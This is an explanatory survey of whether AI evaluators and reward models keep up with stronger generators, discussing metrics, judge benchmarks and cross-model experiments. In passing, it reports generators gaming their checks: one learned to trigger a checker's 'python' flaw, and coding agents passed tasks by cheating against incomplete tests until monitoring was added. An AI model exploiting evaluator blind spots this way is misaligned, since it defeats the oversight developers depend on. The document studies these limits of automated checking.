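# Measuring whether AI evaluation keeps up with AI generation over successive models

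## What it means for evaluation to fall behind generation

Language models write far more programs, proofs and answers than people can read, and developers increasingly have other models check the output. The model that produces the answers is the generator, and the model that checks them is the evaluator. Researchers also call evaluators judges, verifiers, critics or reward models, depending on the job, but all of them have to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both generators and evaluators improve from year to year. Evaluation falls behind generation if the best evaluators at one date judge the newest generators' answers less reliably than earlier evaluators judged the answers of generators from their own time.

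### What evaluators are for

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for evaluators: ranking models, supplying rewards in training, and picking the best of several candidate answers.

In reinforcement learning, a generator makes many attempts at a problem, an evaluator scores each one, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a theorem-proving model this way. Its evaluator, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but small errors or gaps remain, and 0 if it contains a fatal flaw. That score is the generator's reward, so a proof with a flaw that the evaluator misses gets the same reward as a sound proof. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that random mistakes by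 the evaluator mostly slow learning down, whereas mistakes that the generator can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment cited in the survey, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers that contained the trigger word "python". The generator's first-attempt success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

Evaluators also check generators' output before it reaches users. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company by October 2025. A bug that such a reviewer misses may go out with the product. Researchers also use evaluators to compare competing models. Shao and colleagues compared their generator with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems by having their own evaluator grade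 each proof eight times and taking the majority vote, so the ranking is only as reliable as that evaluator.

### How to score an evaluator

Scoring an evaluator requires answers already known to be correct or incorrect. A response pair is two answers to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, such as 102 and 112 for 17 × 6. The label marks which one is correct, here 102.

Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which the evaluator picks the correct answer in both orders of presentation. Each pair is shown in both orders because many evaluators favour an answer for its position. An evaluator that always chose the first answer would be right half the time if each pair were shown once, but its consistent accuracy would be zero. One that guessed at random each time would score about 25%.

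Many evaluators judge answers one at a time, and measuring their accuracy requires two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, so an evaluator that accepts 90 of 100 correct answers has a rate of 90%. The true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, so if it rejects 60 of 100 incorrect answers, the rate is 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 75%.

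Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of evaluation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, point out that if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time without detecting a single error. That rater's balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The problem gets worse over successive models. If one model is right 60% of the time and its successor 90%, the rater's plain accuracy rises by 30 points, which would look like progress in evaluation even though the rater still detects no errors.

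Balanced accuracy also has a direct meaning in training. If the evaluator's mistakes are random, Gupta and Joshi explain, the learning signal shrinks by a factor

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

For the evaluator above, J is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, so half the signal remains. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, J is zero and the generator learns nothing. Below 50%, the generator learns the wrong thing because J is negative.

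Evaluators with the same balanced accuracy can still differ in how useful they are. Suppose a generator solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and a system submits a random one of the attempts that the evaluator accepts. Out of 100 attempts, the evaluator above accepts 27 correct answers and 28 incorrect ones, so the submitted answer is correct 49% of the time. If the rates are swapped, so that the evaluator accepts 60% of correct answers and rejects 90% of incorrect ones, balanced accuracy is still 75%. But the evaluator now accepts 18 correct answers and 7 incorrect ones, so the submitted answer is correct 72% of the time. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that drawing more attempts cannot raise the system's accuracy above these percentages. More attempts only make the evaluator more likely to accept at least one.

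Whether it matters more to catch errors or to avoid false alarms depends on the evaluator's job. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate false alarms in the checks they use for training, where catching errors matters more, but they tuned their deployed reviewer to raise few, because programmers stop using one that raises too many. A series that tracks evaluators over time should therefore publish both rates next to the average.

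### Two opposed expectations

One argument that evaluators should have little trouble keeping up is that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Jason Wei (2025) calls this "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of factoring. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and the difference becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long. If most work resembled factoring, an evaluator could check the work of a much stronger generator.

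Much work is not much easier to check than to do. Wei lists tasks where checking saves little effort, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and tasks where checking is harder. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing whether a new diet is healthy takes years, although anyone can propose one in a sentence. He also observes that preparation can make checking trivial, as an answer key does for a competition problem and good test cases do for a program. But someone has to solve a problem to write its answer key, so answer keys don't help with unsolved problems, where a strong generator is most useful.

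The opposite expectation is that better generators make errors that are harder to find. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) described this problem for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, noting that as the model becomes more accurate, "its mistakes become more subtle". Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation based on reading the answers. Weak generators contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason coherently from it to a wrong conclusion. One evaluator in their study, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator and 17% of those from a strong one. Written explanations do not seem to solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that explanations from the most accurate ones tended to help raters least, mainly when the answers were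 wrong.

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) goes further in *The Verification Horizon*, claiming that the old asymmetry is reversing for coding agents. They argue that any practical check, such as a set of software tests, captures only part of what the user wanted, and that a generator trained against the check learns to exploit the part left out. They conclude that no fixed check stays useful as the generator improves, so the evaluator has to develop along with it. Their results give some hope that it can. After they filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks it passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three test sets.

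These two expectations are less contradictory than they look, because Wei compares checking an answer with producing it, while the pessimists mostly compare checking this year's answers with checking last year's. Checking can always be easier than producing and still get harder over time. Whether evaluation keeps up then depends on whether evaluators improve quickly enough to offset the added difficulty, and reasoning about the nature of tasks will not settle that.

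Experience inside a large developer has not settled the question either. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports Wei. When they gave the reviewer less computation, though, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, so the researchers expect both to grow more intelligent together, but they report "no clean direct measurement" of whether checking keeps its advantage.

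### Why a rising or falling score is not enough

The obvious way to get a measurement is to test evaluators year after year, and there are two ways to choose the test. A fixed set keeps the same answers from one model generation to the next. A refreshed set replaces them with answers from the newest generators. An invented example shows how differently the same facts can look:

| Balanced accuracy | Answers from 2025 generators | Answers from 2026 generators |
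|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 evaluator | 80% | 60% |
| Best 2026 evaluator | 90% | 80% |

Evaluators improved by ten points on the fixed set of 2025 answers. The 2025 evaluator's accuracy would fall by twenty points if it were tested on newer answers. Same-generation accuracy is the accuracy of each date's best evaluator on answers from that date's best generators. It stayed at 80%, so evaluation kept pace with generation.

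An evaluator's score on a fixed set can rise even as it falls behind the generator, because the set contains none of the newer and perhaps subtler errors. Gupta and Joshi note that almost every published error rate for evaluators used in training comes from a fixed set of outputs, while the generator's outputs keep changing as it learns. They suspect that these error rates understate the problem, though nobody has measured this directly during training.

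A falling score on a refreshed test set is also hard to interpret, because newer tests usually differ from older ones in more than the generator. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators find the first error in mathematical solutions. One evaluator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older test of the same task. (The score is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so a large difference between them lowers it.) The new test uses answers from much stronger generators and harder problems, mostly from recent olympiads. In addition, 78.5% of its items are open-ended, against about 10% in ProcessBench, and its graders marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The two scores don't show how much of the 41-point drop each change caused. The drop also doesn't show that evaluators in general fell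 behind, since GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the new test and reached 86.5% balanced accuracy when it judged every step separately.

The true positive and true negative rates can help explain why evaluation falls behind. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, harder problems mainly lowered the true positive rate, because evaluators often solved the problem wrongly and then rejected correct answers. Stronger generators mainly lowered the true negative rate. A drop mainly in the true negative rate therefore suggests that stronger generators are the cause, although results from one group of models are weak evidence about others.

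Worse labels alone can lower an evaluator's measured accuracy. If 2% of the labels are wrong, independently of the evaluator's mistakes, an evaluator that judges 90% of answers correctly has a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 88.4%. If 12% are wrong, the same evaluator scores 80.4%, eight points lower. Gupta and Joshi report error rates of about this size, with wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on steps in mathematical solutions. Labelling errors are probably more common on harder problems, so label quality may decline as generators improve.

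### Four design choices

Measuring whether evaluation is keeping up requires choosing whose answers the evaluators will judge. Answers from the newest generators are the ones that matter in practice, and having evaluators also judge a fixed set of answers shows how much they have improved. Giving old and new generators the same problems ensures that harder questions aren't mistaken for subtler errors. This works only until a strong generator solves nearly all the old problems, leaving few wrong answers to test evaluators on.

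The labels need to come from a source that stays reliable as the answers get harder to judge. Experts are the natural choice, but their labeling takes a lot of time. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, about two and a half hours each, and each refresh of the labels requires the same work again. Software tests, machine-checked proofs and forecasts whose outcomes have become known take less human work per answer, but each covers only some kinds of tasks and has its own errors.

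A study can keep the evaluator fixed or let it change. Keeping it fixed isolates the effect of new answers, but developers try to avoid that situation. Shao and colleagues retrained their evaluator on new proofs that it had found hard to judge, and in the last two rounds they replaced all human labelling with repeated readings by models. Even a small adjustment can change the result. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score each answer and accept it if the score is above a threshold. With the threshold fixed, 16 of them accepted more of the wrong answers from the stronger of two generators. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the count fell to 9 of 19, no better than chance. Fixed software tests have no threshold to reset, and in the same study they passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak generator and 31% of those from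 GPT-4o.

Finally, the shortfall can be expressed on three scales. The first, a difference in balanced accuracy, is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because five points may be trivial in one use and serious in another. The second compares the score with the models' general capability, which shows whether they evaluate better or worse than that capability would predict. The third is the evaluation lag, the time between a generator's release and the first evaluator that judges its answers to a set standard. It gives the shortfall in months, which a developer can compare with the time until the next release.

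## How newer model answers changed the difficulty of judge benchmarks

No established public series tests each year's best evaluators on the answers of that year's best generators. The few benchmarks that exist were each made at one date from the answers models gave at the time. On JudgeBench, one of the older ones, the best scores have climbed from 64% for ordinary chat models in 2024 to about 95% in 2026. Scores are lower again on newer benchmarks, which use newer answers. These results are consistent with evaluators improving while answers became harder to judge, but part of the drop comes from the newer benchmarks' different problems and scoring rules.

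### How JudgeBench makes pairs

Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench in October 2024. They began with questions that had answer keys or software tests: university-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, logic puzzles and mathematics problems from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, then took one correct and one incorrect answer from each remaining question. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. They made a second set of 270 pairs the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

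Taking both answers from one model removes some easy clues. Two models write in different styles, and the weaker one's mistakes may stand out. In the GPT-4o set, correct and incorrect answers have almost the same average length, 562 and 561 tokens (words or parts of words), so preferring long answers doesn't help a judge.

GPT-4o's consistent accuracy on the first set was 50.9% when asked only for a verdict and 56.6% when asked to work out its own answer first. Random guessing would score only about 25% on this measure, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues use for comparison. An evaluator would score about 50% if it consistently favored answers for a reason unrelated to correctness, such as having more equations. GPT-4o therefore did better than random guessing, though it was still wrong or inconsistent on almost half the pairs.

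The low score is partly a result of the benchmark's design. Every pair comes from a question that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong, and a model that cannot reliably answer a question is likely to struggle to tell good answers from bad ones. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, close to its 56.6% as an evaluator. Three other models also scored about the same in both roles. Programming was an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly, the opposite of what we would expect if checking were easier than solving.

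The second set was harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on its own answers. Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote neither set, fell from 52.3% to 45.2%. The second set has a smaller share of reasoning and mathematics pairs, but this would have lowered Llama's score by only about 0.1 points if its accuracy in each subject had stayed the same. The cause must lie in the particular questions or in the answers, and the comparison does not separate the two.

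### JudgeBench nears its ceiling

JudgeBench's 620 pairs have not changed since October 2024, when ScalerLab, which hosts the data, last updated them. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, had reached 80.9% on the GPT-4o pairs. In July 2025 *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2025) reported near-perfect accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that such benchmarks could no longer track the newest models. However, that comparison covered only programming problems, on which o3-mini had already scored 100%, and the rest of JudgeBench was not yet solved.

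Two later studies tested newer evaluators on all 350 pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 evaluators in March and April 2026, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reported results for more recent models in November.

| Evaluator | Tested by | Scoring | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues | Both orders must agree | 56.6% |
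| o3-mini (high effort) | Tan and colleagues | Both orders must agree | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | Norman and colleagues | One verdict per pair | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Norman and colleagues | One verdict per pair | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Norman and colleagues | One verdict per pair | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Subramanian | Average over both orders | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Subramanian | Average over both orders | 94.7% |

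Only rows from the same study are safe to compare. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in the second study than in the first, on the same pairs, because Norman and colleagues used a more lenient scoring rule and a different prompt. They also excluded ties and suppressed the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the 30-point rise from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro under one method is far too large to be an artefact of scoring.

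The benchmark becomes uninformative as scores approach the ceiling. At 94.7%, Opus 5.5 disagrees with the label on about 19 of 350 pairs, and the sampling error is more than ±2 points, so its lead over GPT-5.6 means little. Some of those 19 labels may be wrong. Evidence from RewardBench, another benchmark of response pairs, suggests this because leading evaluators tend to fail on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors that frontier evaluators from different companies make there. Wrong labels would produce such a correlation, but so would weaknesses that the models share, and the experiment did not identify the cause. Experts could check for wrong labels by reviewing the few pairs on which all the best evaluators disagree with the label.

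An experiment by Subramanian suggests why a fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve. He tested 14 small, fast evaluators that output a probability without written reasoning. On their own, they scored between 67% and 85% on JudgeBench. Then GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each question, and the evaluators only had to decide which response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 scored between 90% and 93%, about the same as the best reasoning models. Most of the difficulty of JudgeBench therefore lies in answering its questions. Once models can answer these questions, which date from 2024, they can easily judge old responses to them. High scores on JudgeBench are weak evidence of how well a model judges answers to questions that the newest models still get wrong.

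### Newer problems and newer answers

CodeJudgeBench, by Jiang and colleagues, applies the same recipe to newer material. Its problems come from LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. A researcher can then test a model on problems published after its training data ends, which it cannot have memorised. Jiang and colleagues used 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025 and built three kinds of pair:

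- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** A generator writes several programs for a problem. A program that passes all of LiveCodeBench's tests counts as correct, and one that fails any test counts as incorrect. (The tests themselves sometimes miss faults.)
- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The generator receives one of the failed programs with its error message and tries several times to fix it. The same tests label the attempts.
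- **Test generation (840 pairs).** The generator receives a problem and an input, and predicts the output that a correct program would give. The label comes from comparing this with the true output.

The benchmark contains 5,352 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied answers for all three tasks, and four more models, including Claude 4 Opus, supplied answers for code generation. Jiang and colleagues then tested 26 evaluators. Every evaluator they also tested on programming pairs from older benchmarks did much worse on the new pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with 82.0% on code generation, 84.9% on repair and 79.5% on test generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without extended reasoning, scored 58.3%, 65.9% and 53.2%.

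These scores are averages over the two orders, so random guessing earns 50%. They are more lenient than JudgeBench's, since an evaluator that averages 82% may be right in both orders on as few as 64% of pairs. The test was strict in another respect, because the evaluators could not run the code. Jiang and colleagues chose this to avoid executing large numbers of programs. An evaluator that can try a program on a few inputs might catch many errors that are hard to see by reading, so the results are weak evidence about code reviewers that have such tools.

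Swapping the order of the two programs changed some evaluators' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate when the correct program came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Norman and colleagues took a similar measure, the share of pairs on which an evaluator reverses its verdict after a swap. The median rose from 9% on MT-Bench, an older set of chat answers, to 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 8% to 25%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged JudgeBench almost perfectly, it fell by about 40%. Order seems to matter most when an evaluator can't identify the right answer. The reversal rate is therefore a useful addition to a series of measurements, and computing it requires no labels. A rise among the best evaluators would suggest that new answers had become too hard for them to judge. A low rate wouldn't show that they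 were accurate, because an evaluator can be wrong in both orders.

Accuracy also depended heavily on which model had written the programs:

| Evaluator (code generation) | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4% | 77.6% | 69.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 88.2% | 72.3% | 61.3% |
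| Average of 12 evaluators | 79.5% | 69.3% | 62.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were the hardest to judge for all 12 evaluators in this comparison. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style and formatting influence the evaluators, since correctness does not depend on who wrote a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also make subtler mistakes than Gemini 2.5 Flash, or the columns may contain different problems.

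### Which problems survive

Like JudgeBench, CodeJudgeBench keeps a problem only if a generator gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. If a generator makes five attempts at each problem, a problem that it solves half the time has a 94% chance of yielding a pair of one right and one wrong answer. If its successor solves the same problem 99% of the time, the chance falls to 5%. Problems that the older generator never solved start to yield pairs when the successor solves them occasionally. The problems that are kept therefore get harder as generators improve.

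Both benchmarks show the first half of this effect, the shrinking supply of usable pairs. With five answers to each of the same 1,400 exam questions, Tan and colleagues got usable pairs from 347 questions for GPT-4o and only 233 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues took five programs per problem from each Gemini model and got pairs from 430 problems for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 256 for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

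Claude 4 Opus yielded only 200 pairs, compared with 430 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fewer attempts per problem could explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts for Claude 4 Opus. Gemini 2.5 Flash had five attempts at each problem. Of its 430 problems, 267 had four correct programs, 90 had two or three, and 73 had one. Two programs drawn at random from the five include one correct and one incorrect 40% of the time if there was a single failure or a single success, and 60% of the time if the split was three to two. With only two attempts per problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore have yielded about 267 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.6 + 73 × 0.4 = 190 pairs. With three attempts, it would have yielded about 285.

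A smaller number of pairs does not always mean a stronger generator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded 325 pairs from five attempts, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model that fails the same problems every time will also yield few pairs. A smaller set is not always harder to judge, either. Jiang and colleagues sorted pairs by how many of the top evaluators judged them correctly, and the hardest group contains 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's code-generation pairs but about a third of Claude 4 Opus's.

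Dropping problems also changes what a score means. *JURIST* (2026), a paper on training small evaluators to choose among programs, gives results for a full set of LiveCodeBench problems and for only the mixed ones, which had both correct and incorrect programs. Choosing at random among DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's programs gave a correct one 76.0% of the time on all problems, but 53.2% on the mixed ones. The paper's own evaluator scored 84.7% on all problems and 90.2% on the mixed ones. These four numbers imply that only about 23.5% of the problems were mixed. On about 63.5%, every program was correct, so any choice was correct, and on the remaining 13%, none was. A set of pairs would have tested evaluators on less than a quarter of the problems and left out all those the generator never solved, where a good evaluator should reject every program.

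Judging answers singly avoids this loss. *Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026) introduced USACO-JUDGE, a set of 900 programs for 39 problems from that year's USA Computing Olympiad contests. Five models wrote the programs, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Because the set contains both accepted and rejected programs, it can be used to measure true positive and true negative rates separately, which pairs don't allow. Judging one program at a time is also closer to code review, where the reviewer usually has no second program for comparison. It seems to be harder than judging pairs. When Jiang and colleagues had ten evaluators rate programs one at a time from 1 to 5, the two programs in a pair got the same rating about half the time. USACO-JUDGE shows that contests with known dates can still supply fresh tests for recent generators. But with only 39 problems, a few unusual ones could move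 the score by several points, however many programs each problem has.

Refreshing a set of pairs changes which problems it contains as well as the answers, even if its makers start from the same list of problems each time. If they published the number of attempts and the number of problems dropped for each generator, readers could at least see how large the change was.

### RewardBench 2 and usefulness in training

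Changing the format can also lower scores. RewardBench, from 2024, contains nearly 3,000 pairs, most of them from older datasets, and its scores are now close to the maximum. Norman and colleagues measured 88.3% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of 7 points, compared with 30 on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues had already reported scores of up to 97% on the mathematics and programming parts of RewardBench, and suspected that evaluators had been trained on some of the same data.

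*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts on six subjects, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, and the answers come from 20 models and some human writers. On most prompts, the evaluator must pick the one correct answer from four. Evaluators scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best reached 84.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.5%.

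The format alone could account for much of that difference. With four answers, an evaluator has to compare the right answer with three others. If it gets each comparison right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all three right 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), a drop of 17 points with no change in the difficulty of the answers. Mistakes on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would make the real effect smaller, but a 20-point drop still doesn't measure how much harder the newer answers are. Some of the drop may also reflect inflated scores on the first version. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the old test. By November 2026, Subramanian had measured 88.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a sample of 300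 prompts from the new version, so scores there are also approaching the maximum, though more slowly than they did on JudgeBench.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether a high score on RewardBench 2 predicts a reward model's usefulness, and found that it depends on the use. They tested selection by having a small generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. Reward models that did better on RewardBench 2 tended to pick more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

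Results differed for training, where the researchers used 17 reward models to train the same generator with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Very inaccurate reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced generators of about the same quality. Beyond that minimum accuracy, it mattered more whether the reward model and the generator descended from the same model. When they didn't, training went much worse, even if the reward model was among the highest scorers. Other evaluator benchmarks had the same weakness. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

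In a series that tracks evaluators, a five-point gain may therefore matter a good deal to someone choosing among finished answers and hardly at all to someone training a model. Even the 0.87 correlation comes from the answers of one small generator. It could weaken as generators improve and make different mistakes, so whoever runs the series would have to remeasure it periodically.

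## Two experiments on how stronger generators affect evaluators

On CodeJudgeBench, evaluators did worst on programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three generators compared, but those programs may also have answered harder problems. Two experiments from 2025 avoided this problem by comparing generators on the same problems, and in both, evaluators made more mistakes on stronger generators' answers. In the second experiment, evaluators trained on weaker models' answers lost one to six points of consistent accuracy on stronger models' answers to mathematics problems, and retraining on newer answers recovered the loss on average.

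### Fifteen models judge each other's answers

Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models both answer problems and judge answers. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Every problem had a known final answer, so software could label most responses by comparing them with it.

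Each model answered every problem 64 times, for a total of about 4.3 million answers. This many attempts gives a good estimate of how often each model solves each problem and also reveals the rare mistakes of strong models. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time has a 47% chance of failing at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 5% in five attempts.

From each set of 64 answers, Zhou and colleagues drew eight for the evaluators to judge, four correct and four incorrect where the generator had produced enough of both. They gave the evaluator the problem and one answer, but not the known solution. The evaluator wrote out its reasoning, then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

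Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so a fair comparison required errors from every generator on the same problems. To measure the true negative rate, the researchers kept only the problems that each of the 15 generators had gotten wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer from each generator per problem. For the true positive rate, they kept the problems that every generator had solved at least once. They repeated the random choice of answers eight times and averaged the results.

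As mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate fell from 68% on Llama-3.1-8B's errors to 17% on Qwen3-32B's. Those figures are for mathematics, but true negative rates fell in all three subjects and for nearly all evaluators. True positive rates rose slightly as generators got stronger. Most were above 70%, and they approached 100% for the strongest generators. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its balanced accuracy in mathematics would be 84% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58.5% on Qwen3-32B's, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

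That pair of numbers may exaggerate the effect of generator strength, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba and may have similar weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work that found evaluators particularly effective on answers from other model families. But this similarity can't explain the whole pattern, because evaluators from other companies also missed more of the strong generators' errors.

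The effect matters considerably when an evaluator filters answers. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and the evaluator accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the evaluator rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it rejects 17%, 63% are correct, a gain of 3 points. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when GPT-4o filtered the answers of all 15 generators, with the strongest generators gaining little. On mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after.

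A better evaluator did not help much with strong generators either. GPT-4o was clearly better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering answers from weak and medium generators, but its advantage shrank as generators improved, because both evaluators missed most of the stronger generators' errors. On the reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the strongest generator's wrong answers than GPT-4o did. If the researchers had tested the two evaluators only on weak generators' answers, they would have overestimated how much the better one helps with strong generators.

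### Why stronger generators' errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues think that evaluators rely on visible mistakes, and that strong generators make fewer of them. One problem in their study is to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted this case among the even sums and gave the probability as 100%. An evaluator can reject this answer without solving the problem, because the answer contradicts itself.

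To test the explanation on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic mistakes of calculation or fact, and missing final answers. They report that the results support it. But GPT-4.1-mini is an evaluator too, and it may overlook contradictions in well-written answers. Strong generators' wrong answers would then seem to contain fewer surface errors than they do. People could check this by reading a few hundred of the answers.

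Harder problems, unlike stronger generators, mainly lowered the true positive rate, because evaluators often compared answers with their own wrong solutions. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the generator's answer.

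This habit can push an evaluator below chance on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the evaluator always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answers that match its own, which is half of them if the generator picks evenly between the two wrong options. Its true positive rate is 0% and its true negative rate is 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance scores on their hardest reasoning questions, some of which have three options, but not in mathematics or on ten-option knowledge questions. A series that tracks evaluators should therefore avoid questions with only a few possible answers.

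Models that solved more problems were usually better evaluators, but this relationship did not hold at either end of the difficulty scale. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as evaluators. At the other end, a model that can solve a problem can still accept a flawed argument for a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points.

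The main results held with two other prompts, one of which told the evaluator to solve the problem first, and with a larger evaluator, Qwen3-235B. The most relevant check used versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length before giving a verdict, as most leading models now do. These evaluators also rejected a smaller share of the errors from stronger generators, but their true negative rates fell from high to middling, while those of the ordinary evaluators often ended up low. Long reasoning seems to reduce the problem without removing it. Wrong labels may also explain some of the decline, because when a generator makes fewer real errors, mislabelled correct answers make up a larger share of its supposed errors.

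### What a full table of evaluators and generators shows

Zhou and colleagues' results form a table with a row for each of 15 evaluators and a column for each of 15 generators. As in the invented example with 2025 and 2026 models, reading across a row shows how much harder the answers become to evaluate, and reading down a column shows how much better the evaluators become.

Zhou and colleagues ordered their models by strength. If the models were ordered by release date instead, with the best evaluator and the best generator from each date, the diagonal of the table would show same-generation accuracy. Testing evaluators on a fixed set such as JudgeBench fills only one column, and testing only the newest evaluators on the newest answers fills only one cell on the diagonal. A flat diagonal could mean that neither side improved or that both improved equally, and distinguishing these cases requires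 the rest of the table.

Such a table can grow over time. Moving from four generations to five adds nine cells, because the new evaluator judges all five sets of answers and the four old evaluators judge the new generator's answers. This requires saved copies of the old answers and continued access to the old evaluators, but companies withdraw their older models. If some of the evaluators are open models, part of the table can always be extended.

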